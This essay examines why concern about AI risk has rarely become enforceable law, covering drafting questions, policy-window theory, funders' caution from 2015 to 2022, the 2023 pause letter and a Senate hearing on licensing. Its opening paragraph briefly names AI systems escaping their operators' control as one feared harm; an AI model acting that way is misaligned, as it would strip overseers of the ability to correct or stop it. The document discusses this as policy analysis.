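# Why it has been hard to turn AI safety advocacy into workable regulation

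## What a proposal must settle before a government can act on it

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and that someone should act to prevent it. These harms include AI helping people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and AI systems escaping their operators' control. AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments make for those who build, sell or use AI systems. Since about 2015, advocates have persuaded many people that the danger is serious, but they have found it much harder to turn that concern into law.

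There has been little agreement on what a law against the gravest AI risks should require, despite the large number of AI bills. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. Those bills ranged from deepfakes to biased decision-making software to rogue AI systems, and the press called all of them "AI legislation".

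### Warnings, goals, types of policy and rules

In 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most striking warning about AI. The statement contains only a warning, so two people could sign it and disagree about every measure a government might take.

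A goal is more definite because it describes an outcome to bring about or avoid. One such goal is that no company releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. But *Legislative Proposals* (Beth, Saturno and Davis, 2003), a guide written for the US Congress, cautions that defining an outcome is seldom enough to determine how to achieve it.

The means of regulation come in a few standard types. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) defines disclosure as requiring developers or deployers to share information with the public about a system's performance, training data, design or uses. Licensing requires them to get government approval before they develop or deploy a system. In an audit, an outsider checks the system or the company's conduct against some standard. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards.

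Licensing is meant to prevent harm. LawAI considers prevention most valuable when the damage is irreversible, though it requires lawmakers to predict the harm. Liability mainly compensates victims after the harm, but the prospect of paying also deters. It works poorly when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns, as it normally would in a catastrophe. Disclosure meets the least resistance of the four tools, though it can expose trade secrets and, in the United States, may conflict with constitutional limits on compelled speech.

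A proposal must do more than name a type of policy, because "licensing" covers both a driving licence and a licence to run a nuclear reactor. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for members of the US House, sets out three steps in its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026): identifying the problem, articulating a policy that would solve it by specific means, and then drafting. The office adds that legislation is sometimes the wrong answer because nobody can state the policy specifically enough, or because enforcement is hopeless.

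A single word in a bill can change what the law covers. Suppose a bill defines "frontier model", the usual term for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. If the definition begins with "means", the list that follows is complete and the law does not cover a model outside it, but if it begins with "includes", a court may add to the list. Drafters have to make such choices early because a bill in Congress must be in statutory language when a member introduces it. As Rubin (2018) points out, they have therefore settled the basic design before elected representatives or the public scrutinise any of it.

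### Seven questions

The House drafters ask about scope, administration, enforcement, timing and fit with existing law. Beth and colleagues add the powers of the enforcing agency, and LawAI adds whether anyone can observe compliance at all. For rules on dangerous AI models, the questions come down to these:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must the covered party do?
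4. How does anyone judge whether it has complied?
5. Which body judges, with what powers and what staff?
6. What is the penalty for a breach?
7. When does the duty start?

An implementable proposal is specific enough to enact and enforce, which means it answers each of these questions. Congress can leave some answers to an agency, but it must supply a standard that limits the agency's discretion.

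Now take the sentence "developers should test dangerous models before release". Few people who worry about AI at all would object to it.

A proposal must define which developers it covers. OpenAI favours mandatory federal safety requirements, but its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, would apply them only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and not to startups or small developers. That limit loses the support of people who fear that cheaper models will soon be able to do serious harm. Covering every developer loses the support of startups and academic researchers. It may also lose people who distrust big technology companies, since large firms can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small rivals can. Some critics would withdraw their support under either definition. The computer scientists Arvind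 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, hold that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on where and how somebody uses it.

A rule that requires safety testing cannot apply only to "dangerous" models, because the test is meant to find out which models are dangerous. The drafter needs a proxy that can be observed before testing, such as a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Any proxy will cover some harmless models and miss some harmful ones, and people disagree about which error is worse.

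The word "release" raises a similar problem. Lehane reports that OpenAI introduced a compulsory evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) for its model Astra before the model went into wider use inside the company. If a rule on release counts use by a company's own staff, it covers private research, and people who had ordinary product safety in mind may object. If it doesn't count such use, it applies too late for people who think the danger begins in the laboratory.

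A proposal must also settle what it means by "test". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research at the time. They found that many kinds of risk had no evaluation, and that researchers were unsure how well the existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to measure. Testing has developed since, but drafters must still choose between prescribing a particular test, which will go out of date and which companies can tune their models to pass, and asking for "adequate" testing, which leaves companies guessing what the law requires.

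The sentence also leaves out what happens when a model does badly, and the coalition is probably most divided on this point. The rule is a form of disclosure if the developer may publish the poor result and release the model anyway, but it is licensing if the developer must wait for an official's permission. People who agreed with the original sentence may have had either in mind.

A proposal must also settle how compliance will be judged. An inspector can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review, but checking whether its internal practice matches its public promises is far harder. LawAI notes that enforcement then depends on whistleblowers, audits or investigations. A duty that is easy to enforce therefore amounts to filing a document, which will disappoint anyone who wanted to know whether the testing was any good. A more demanding duty would let outsiders examine models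 and methods, and some developers who were willing to test will not want that.

A proposal must also settle who will examine the companies. Beth and colleagues write that law is in general "not self-enforcing", and an agency without expertise or money can't enforce a duty. Reuel and colleagues found that governing institutions lack technical talent. Hiring from AI companies would help, but it would also raise concerns about industry influence. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often ends up serving the regulated firms, and Carvão and colleagues list the usual ways this happens: superior expertise, staff who move between industry and government, and the power to set the agenda. Private auditors could ease the staffing shortage, but in many areas Congress cannot give substantive federal authority to private parties unless an executive-branch official has the final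 say. There is also disagreement over whether requirements should be federal or state. Lehane would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but supports state laws while Congress does nothing.

The chance that a violator will be fined matters at least as much as the size of the fine. A $1 million fine that reaches one violator in twenty costs each violator $50,000 on average, which a large company can treat as a business expense. LawAI goes further and holds that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity, so spending on detection may do more than raising the fine. Supporters of a tough-looking law and supporters of a modest one could both dislike this conclusion, because it calls for a well-funded inspectorate.

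Finally, a proposal must set a date for the duty to take effect. If it takes effect immediately, companies will have to comply before the agency has hired anyone or decided what counts as a proper test. But during a long preparation period, models that worried the proposal's supporters may come into use.

The losses compound. If each answer keeps 85% of the remaining supporters, and losses over different questions are independent, 32% remain after seven answers. These numbers are made up, and real coalitions are messier because exemptions win some people back and a single powerful objector can outweigh many mild supporters. Still, nearly everyone can favour testing even when no particular testing law has majority support.

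### Why timing matters

A complete proposal can fail because it arrives at the wrong time. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US federal agenda. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon described policymaking as three separate "streams", rather than the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out options and a politician picks the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to the next. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop and trade solutions. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups, the national mood and other things that give policymakers a motive to act. Major change needs all three streams to meet during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before that happens.

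The policy stream is slow because proposals go through what Kingdon called softening, in which specialists revise them until they look technically feasible, tolerable in cost, acceptable to the specialists' own community and likely to get a hearing from elected officials. That takes much longer than public attention lasts, so successful advocates prepare the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon took the idea in part from an older model of decision-making, in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Having a solution also matters for advocates who only warn, because attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

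People who work on AI policy often talk about policy windows. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that the window that opened with ChatGPT in late 2022 had been too small for safety organisations' ambitions. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends drafting blueprints for rules that have no chance today, so that they are ready when interest returns. In September 2026, Lehane wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now".

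Kingdon's metaphor of a policy window is less precise than it sounds. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) acknowledges complaints that scholars define the framework's terms inconsistently. Of 3,459 articles that cited the framework from 2014 to 2022, it counts 334 as real applications. When a window closes without a law, one observer can say the window was too small and another that nobody had a proposal ready, and Kingdon's framework gives no way to tell who is right.

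A different timing problem is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line Evgeny Morozov picked out for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people know the effects, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

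A testing law written early may lock in poor guesses about which tests matter, while one written late has to fit around products that many people already depend on. The problem is worse if Kingdon is right that it often takes a visible harm to draw attention, since visible harm tends to come late. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to act. This is attractive as long as acting later will still work, which some of those who warn of irreversible harm doubt.

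### Four rival explanations

Despite so much concern about AI safety, there are few implementable proposals. One explanation is that people disagree about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and which harms will follow. The law article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* finds that calls for regulation are widespread, but that there is little consensus on which harms regulation should address or what it should do about them. If factual disagreement is the main obstacle, people who share a forecast should be able to agree on the text of a proposal, and drafts should converge as evidence comes in.

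Another explanation is that the necessary technical methods did not exist. Reuel and colleagues observed that in 2024 both the EU and the United States required developers to report on large models, but there was no method to verify whether someone was training one. If this explanation is right, we would expect drafts to be vague exactly where no reliable method exists, and to become precise once researchers develop one.

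Alternatively, the ideas may have been good enough, but too few people turned them into statutory language, found sponsors and kept lobbying. If so, a proposal with a drafted text and persistent advocates should get further than an equally sound one without them.

The remaining possible explanation is organised opposition from those who would bear the costs of regulation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, notes that industry met the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did in 2023. That figure measures access, not influence. The essay's remedy is more advocacy, which would fit the drafting-and-lobbying explanation equally well. If opposition matters most, specific and technically feasible bills should still fail or be weakened, while vague ones pass unopposed.

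The four are hard to separate in practice, because an opponent of a bill can cite uncertain facts or unreliable tests either sincerely or for convenience. An opponent who drops the objection once the drafters change the text to meet it is more likely to have been sincere.

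## 2015 to 2022: agreement on the danger, none on the policy

Between 2015 and 2022, the people most worried about advanced AI mostly chose not to propose laws. Many of them thought they did not yet know which laws would reduce the danger and which would make it worse. Organised opposition had little to do with their choice, because there were hardly any proposals to oppose.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later in 2015, was an early exception. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate it, with the United States doing so through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", the rules might require them to work on computers cut off from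 any network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. The first superhuman system would also have to operate under a rule against harming humanity, though Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement such a rule.

This partly specifies what a company must do, but not where the checkpoint lies, how an inspector would judge compliance or what penalty a violator would face. Altman conceded that critics who found his proposals "not nearly specific enough" would be right. He had also observed that people discussed the dangers a great deal and the remedies very little, partly because "the more one thinks about it the less possible it seems".

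### The case for waiting

By 2017, most people in the small community working on AI safety thought it was too early to propose laws. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, reported a "wide consensus" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was "important not to act or propose concrete policy in this space prematurely". Flynn wrote the essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Flynn has since marked it as no longer endorsed.

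Flynn could not say whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, which means paying even if they were not careless. Lobbying for the wrong policy could do lasting damage, because it is hard to reverse a law you have just lobbied for, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He recommended waiting until the overall picture was clear and then pushing hard.

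Flynn feared that an early law would be hard to change. This is a gloomier view than the Collingridge dilemma, in which acting early at least leaves room to change course.

Flynn thought governments could safely fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested they could fund joint research projects in politically neutral countries. Of the four recommendations, the joint projects came closest to a specific mechanism for preventing an arms race. Miles Brundage, who also wanted to avoid an arms race, commented on a draft and warned that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. As one alternative, he suggested that governments could subsidise existing developers who opened themselves to inspection.

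### Sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, began funding work on AI governance in about 2015 but struggled to find enough good ways to spend the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, explained why in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020).

He began with a success from another field. In 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to draft legislation with their staff. The research led to a bill within months, and by 2013 the resulting programme had helped to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

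Muehlhauser had no equivalent bill for AI. Few people doubted that securing loose warheads would help. In AI he was unsure even about many intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular law. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from doubt about whether a campaign will succeed.

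His arithmetic shows why the risk of harm matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of doing nothing, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one for every $50,000. The grant is then half as good, even though a large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm. If the possible harm were 200 units, the expected value would be zero.

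Open Philanthropy funds only what it expects to do a certain amount of good per dollar, so a goal can miss that bar even if its expected value is well above zero. Muehlhauser added that he was more often unsure whether governance work would do net good or net harm than he was about grants for technical research.

One policy question is whether AI progress should be faster or slower. The argument for slower progress is that researchers need time to learn how to make powerful systems safe, and governments need time to prepare. If that argument is right, a licensing rule that delays each new model by a year would help, and a subsidy for AI computing would do harm.

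One argument for faster progress, which Muehlhauser mentions, is that rapid economic growth may make politics more cooperative, since countries that are all getting richer have less reason to fight over how wealth is divided. Others argue that a slowdown would restrain careful developers and let careless ones catch up. Computer chips might also keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when development resumed, leaving little chance to learn from moderately capable systems. Under these assumptions, the same licensing rule increases the risk, and the subsidy may reduce it.

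Supporters and opponents of delaying AI development can both accept that AI is dangerous. They disagree over whether anyone would use the extra time for safety work, whether rival developers would slow down too, and how much a build-up of unused computing power matters. A compromise does not help much, because if delay is harmful, a shorter delay still does some harm.

A year later, Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue" after hundreds of hours of discussion with people who had worked on these questions for years. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority.) They disagreed on whether faster or slower progress was safer, and on whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system with human values. He thought there might be even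 less consensus than a few years before, perhaps because more people had joined the field and brought more views. Agreement had been easier to reach in his organisation's work on pandemics.

This is one man's summary of private conversations in a small community. He estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist. But he also ran the grantmaking, so his reading of the disagreement affected which work was funded.

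### The survey of 2022

Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic survey of what people in the field believed. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. The questionnaire, described in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and let them suggest others. It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's). Respondents also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

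One of the survey's 53 goals, named in a later reading list, *Slowing AI* (2023), was to shift publication norms towards "don't always publish everything right away". This is a good example of how specific the survey was. The goal is more definite than "be careful", but a lawmaker would still have to decide which results researchers may withhold, for how long and from whom.

The March 2023 public announcement of Rethink Priorities' survey doesn't include ratings for any of the goals. Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in a folder, gave people access on request and asked them to follow a policy on sharing what they read. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) report in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that the folder was opened to anyone with the link in July 2023, partly because one author had changed their view of the risks and benefits, though the sharing policy still applied.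 The survey was meant to help policymakers as well as funders, but for the first four months policymakers had to know about it and ask for access to the summary.

The survey has other limits. More than half of those invited did not answer, and everyone invited came from a group that already took extreme risks seriously. Approving of funding for a goal also doesn't imply support for a law, since someone might want a foundation to pay for research on licensing and still oppose a licensing bill. And a goal could receive a high average rating only because most respondents shared a mistaken forecast.

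The survey preceded ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. One of the survey's authors later wrote that events since then had opened policy windows, and that readers might notice "odd omissions".

Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found much more agreement in 2023 by asking narrower questions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), they asked 92 experts about 50 statements on what leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, reported "overwhelming support" for many of the practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. Someone can think a laboratory should test its models without knowing whether AI progress should be faster or slower. The comparison is rough, since the GovAI researchers asked different people, after ChatGPT's release, about company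 practice rather than law. Still, it suggests that consensus was missing partly because people were asked to settle broad questions about AI's future first.

### Research, training and waiting

Muehlhauser's 2020 account lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, mostly to universities, think tanks and research groups. Some of the money funded research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. Some supported the few goals Open Philanthropy already believed in, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in advanced systems. The rest paid for scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments and companies. This work was attractive because nearly all of it looks useful whether fast AI progress turns out to be good or bad.

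By the same logic, he advised individuals in 2021 to build credibility over many years so that they could hold influential positions during an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was recruiting for a technology policy fellowship. A career guide, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", since it was easy to make things worse by accident.

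In Kingdon's terms, the community was preparing people, but not proposals, for a policy window. Some exceptions appear in the reading list *AI policy ideas* (2023), which includes a 2020 report by Brundage and others on how developers can make claims that outsiders can check, and a 2021 follow-up. But an adviser who reached the right office in Washington would have found few draft bills ready to use.

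Waiting makes sense if one learns something in the meantime. Flynn had expected research to clarify the strategic picture and lead to concrete recommendations. Four years later, Muehlhauser warned that although several people, himself included, had tried to do this research, it was "not clear we have much better strategic clarity". This seems to me the weakest point in the case for waiting, because each further year used up time with no obvious prospect of settling the question.

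Smaller funders were cautious too. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) complained that the fund, which supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, almost never paid for new projects that tried to influence policy. Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, replied that it regularly funded policy research, but that she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. She could think of three such grants in the past year. She feared that a project might promote a harmful policy, make the issue partisan, convince officials that people who care about the long term are incompetent, or crowd out better advocates later.

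Ian David Moss, another participant, thought funders exaggerated these dangers. He argued that lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and the press all try to shape any policy, so a newcomer's bad idea seldom becomes law, and a promising one gets a useful test. He added that funders almost never assessed the risk of not acting. Bergal answered that the projects she remembered rejecting had little upside, because "the policy asks don't seem all that good". She thought the field lacked good, concrete requests for policymakers, at least on AI.

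If Moss was right about testing, the fund's caution was partly circular. It hesitated to pay people to talk to policymakers because the proposals were poor, but talking to policymakers was one way to find out what was wrong with the proposals. The dispute over research and advocacy continued for years.

### The practitioners' reply

People with policy experience had been objecting since Flynn's essay. One commenter, who claimed an inside view of Washington, wrote in 2017 that if AI strategists did nothing, policy would still be made, but less carefully. The commenter added that whoever spoke first would frame the debate, and that a published proposal would attract criticism that improved it.

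This objection applies to Muehlhauser's arithmetic, in which a grant that does nothing scores zero. Zero stands for whatever would have happened without the grant, so if other people are going to write worse laws, the baseline is getting worse and a mediocre proposal may be better than none. The commenter was right that lawmakers would not wait, as the many state bills in 2025 show. Nobody can check whether earlier drafts from people worried about catastrophe would have improved those bills.

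Another commenter on the essay doubted that theorising was a good way to work out AI strategy. The commenter argued that ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience in medicine could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are at least as complicated, so people might learn more by spending time inside them than by theorising.

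The most direct challenge came in a reply to Muehlhauser's 2021 post. The commenter, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, thought that work on intermediate goals was neglected and not especially hard. Staff at several research organisations had repeatedly told the commenter that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. The commenter had also seen very little of the scenario planning and tabletop exercises that other fields use to prepare for an uncertain future.

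As an example, the commenter said that, whatever happens, it would be good if the people with influence over AI were well equipped to make decisions in a crisis. The commenter thought it would help to have clear lines of responsibility in military purchases of software and AI, and to make any regulation expert-driven and focused on outcomes. The commenter expected few longtermists to object, and said the work had "not been difficult".

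Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually convinced only those who already sympathised with its conclusions. People did not agree even on whether to make governments wiser about AI, though in some cases the objection was more that "it won't be that important / decisive" than that it would do harm.

I think that reply shows the commenter wanted goals that nobody was likely to regret, while Muehlhauser wanted goals that would change the odds of a catastrophe by enough to justify the money. A rule on military procurement could easily satisfy the commenter but not Muehlhauser. *A practical guide to long term planning* (2021) describes a similar split between theorists, who wonder why policymakers ignore them, and practitioners, who wonder why academics produce so little they can use.

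Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, distinguished between strategic clarity, consensus and coherence. Strategic clarity means a well-grounded account of the problem that yields a roadmap for action. Strategic consensus means that almost everyone shares the same roadmap. Strategic coherence is a much weaker condition, requiring only that different groups' actions do not catastrophically undermine one another. Maas thought a community might do well, perhaps even better, with several competing roadmaps, provided they were coherent. His 2023 literature review, LawAI's *Advanced AI governance*, still listed contributing to "overall strategic clarity or coherence" among its aims.

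Muehlhauser did not insist on consensus before spending money, but he took its absence as evidence that clarity was missing too. The commenter needed neither consensus nor clarity in Maas's strong sense. For example, someone could draft a procurement rule without having an opinion on whether AI progress should speed up. The rule could require the defence ministry to name an official accountable for each AI system it buys, and auditors could check that it had.

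On modest measures like these, the practitioners seem to me to have had the better argument. The measures were missing more because of a decision to wait, and funders' reluctance to pay for contact with policymakers, than because of any dispute about the facts. But these goals were easy to agree on partly because they avoided the hardest question, whether governments should restrain the development of the most powerful systems. Outcome-based regulation raises that question again, since somebody has to choose the outcomes. People disagreed about the facts bearing on restraint, and better drafting would not have changed that. Even so, Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for US policy in April 2023, before anyone had settled whether faster or slower progress was safer.

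## Spring 2023: lawmakers ask what to do

In the spring of 2023, the public and lawmakers began listening to people who had worried about AI for years. Tens of thousands signed a letter asking for a halt to the largest AI projects, and US senators held a hearing where they asked the head of OpenAI what rules they should write. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". But most of the advice politicians received still lacked the details that make a rule enforceable.

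### The pause letter

On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a pause if the main developers did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

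Nobody can enforce a limit on powerful models without a way to measure how powerful they are. Nine days after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested training compute as a measure in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The pause might cover training runs above "some threshold", but the institute did not propose a number. OpenAI had not published the compute it used for GPT-4, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would have relied on an outsider's estimate. The institute also did not specify who would inspect the data centres, what penalty a cheating company would face, or what would have to happen before training could resume.

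Altman told senators in May that he did not know what developers were supposed to do after the six-month pause the letter called for, or whether they would pause for another six. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model has to pass. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted companies to continue research but hold back AI products from very large numbers of people until outsiders had reviewed them. So even a signatory did not necessarily want the pause, which was the letter's one concrete demand. Senator Cory Booker observed that no body existed to enforce a pause. The question of what a slowdown would involve came up again in July 2026, when AI company employees asked for ways to pace development.

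Three weeks after the letter, the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief with seven recommendations. The institute asked governments to require outside audits and certification, control access to large amounts of computing power, and set up national AI agencies. It also asked them to make developers liable for harm, require watermarks in models so that developers could trace leaks, spend more on safety research, and set standards for identifying AI-generated content.

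Parts of the brief are much closer to legislation than the letter is. The institute recommended making developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for harm. It also recommended laws requiring disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot, and California already had one that other legislatures could copy.

Its recommendations on the most dangerous models were less complete. A developer would have to do a risk assessment before getting access to a large amount of computing power, but the institute did not say how much was large or who would decide whether the assessment was good enough. It left the new agencies to define which systems were covered, giving as examples systems above a certain level of compute and systems that affect a particularly large group of people. A welfare office's eligibility software might easily affect that many people while using far less compute.

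### Twelve ideas and a reply

Muehlhauser's twelve ideas for US policy appeared in the same month as the brief. Many people had been asking him for such a list, and he offered it as his own tentative opinion, not Open Philanthropy's. (He also sat on the board of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.)

Four of the ideas concern frontier models. Muehlhauser would restrict their export and require a licence to develop them, stronger security against theft, and safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor. Three concern hardware: security features on advanced chips, a system for tracking those chips and licensing anyone who assembles a large cluster, and a way to shut clusters down quickly in an emergency. The government would also fund research on AI safety and on information security. The last three ideas are a narrow antitrust exemption so that rival developers could cooperate on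 safety, compulsory reporting of some AI incidents, and clearer liability for harm.

To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of these ideas "in enough detail to allow for immediate implementation", though experts had begun to draft details for most of them. He also warned that any of them might do more harm than good.

He was still unsure whether faster or slower progress was safer, but he partly avoided the question by leaving out laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI down. He instead favoured measures that would reduce particular risks and give the government the power to slow development later, in the most dangerous period. Many of these measures depend on one another. Without chip tracking, a developer could train a model on undeclared machines, and without licences, the security rules would be hard to apply. A legislator who wanted only the security rules would probably have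 to accept the licences and chip tracking too.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list and responded to it in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them leniently, since new iPhones also need regulatory consent and this has not held them back much. He reserved judgement on chip tracking, licences, security rules and testing because he did not know how strict the standard would be or "who exactly is to make the call". He flatly opposed the security features on chips, which he thought would create a "complete surveillance society" for computers and drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it.

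Muehlhauser had described the chip features, including firmware updates, limits on how chips connect to one another and remote shutdown, in more detail than almost anything else on the list. Cowen could therefore object to specifics, whereas on licensing he had to ask what the proposal was. He is only one critic, and he rejected the liability idea even though it was quite vague. Still, a draft could have answered his questions about licensing, while no amount of detail would have removed his objection to chip surveillance.

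Cowen also asked why the list did not target government subsidies that speed AI up. In a footnote that Cowen did not reprint, Muehlhauser had said he now weakly expected such subsidies to do net harm.

### Whether concrete proposals existed

In May, people working on AI governance argued about this in the comments under Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023). Peter Park suggested that Ngo add raising public awareness to his list of useful work, saying that a lack of public support was holding back governance ideas. Ngo disagreed because he thought the field mainly lacked good, concrete proposals, and that public support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems. Another commenter, Akash, replied that some people in the field believed the proposals already existed and needed political backing. He wanted more work on both, but was more excited about building support,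 partly because he thought the field was neglecting it.

Ngo asked to see the proposals. He argued that saying laboratories must pass evaluations was not enough, because politicians would need a solid description of those evaluations. Advances in AI had just created a great deal of political will without any effort from the field, and the best use anyone had found for it was a flawed call for a six-month pause.

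Muehlhauser's admission a few weeks earlier supports Ngo. Akash was right, though, that stricter rules need more political support however well someone drafts them. Ngo's example also shows that drafting was only part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues found that many kinds of risk still had no evaluation a year later, so drafters had nothing solid to describe for those risks.

### The hearing of 16 May

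Two weeks after Ngo's post, a senator asked for the specifics that Ngo thought were missing. A Senate subcommittee had invited Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever having come to "plead with us to regulate them".

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy interrupted to ask, "Which rules?" He also asked Marcus not to "just use concepts".

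The table sets their answers, including what they told other senators that day, against what a rule must settle.

| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above a compute threshold or, preferably, a capability threshold | Companies releasing AI to very large numbers of people | Companies using AI for the highest-risk purposes |
| What triggers the duty? | Crossing the threshold | Release to, say, 100 million people | Use in a setting such as elections |
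| What must they do? | Get a licence and pass safety tests | Show that the benefits outweigh the harms | Assess the impact; disclose training data and performance |
| How is compliance judged? | Test results, checked by independent auditors | Review by outside scientists | Companies attest to their own assessments |
| Who judges? | A new agency | A new agency, probably at Cabinet level | Existing regulators |
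| What is the penalty? | Loss of the licence | Recall of the product | Liability for lack of reasonable care |
| When does it start? | No date; meant for more powerful future systems | No date | No date |

Altman gave the most complete answer. In 2015 he had proposed an agency and an undefined "checkpoint", and he now added a licence, a penalty and a role for auditors. But he still had not defined the threshold for requiring a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities that should require one, he suggested the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. Marcus had already told the senators about research in which language models changed users' opinions, so Altman's second test, read literally, would have covered models already on the market, including those of the startups he wanted to spare. However,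 he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for what current models could do.

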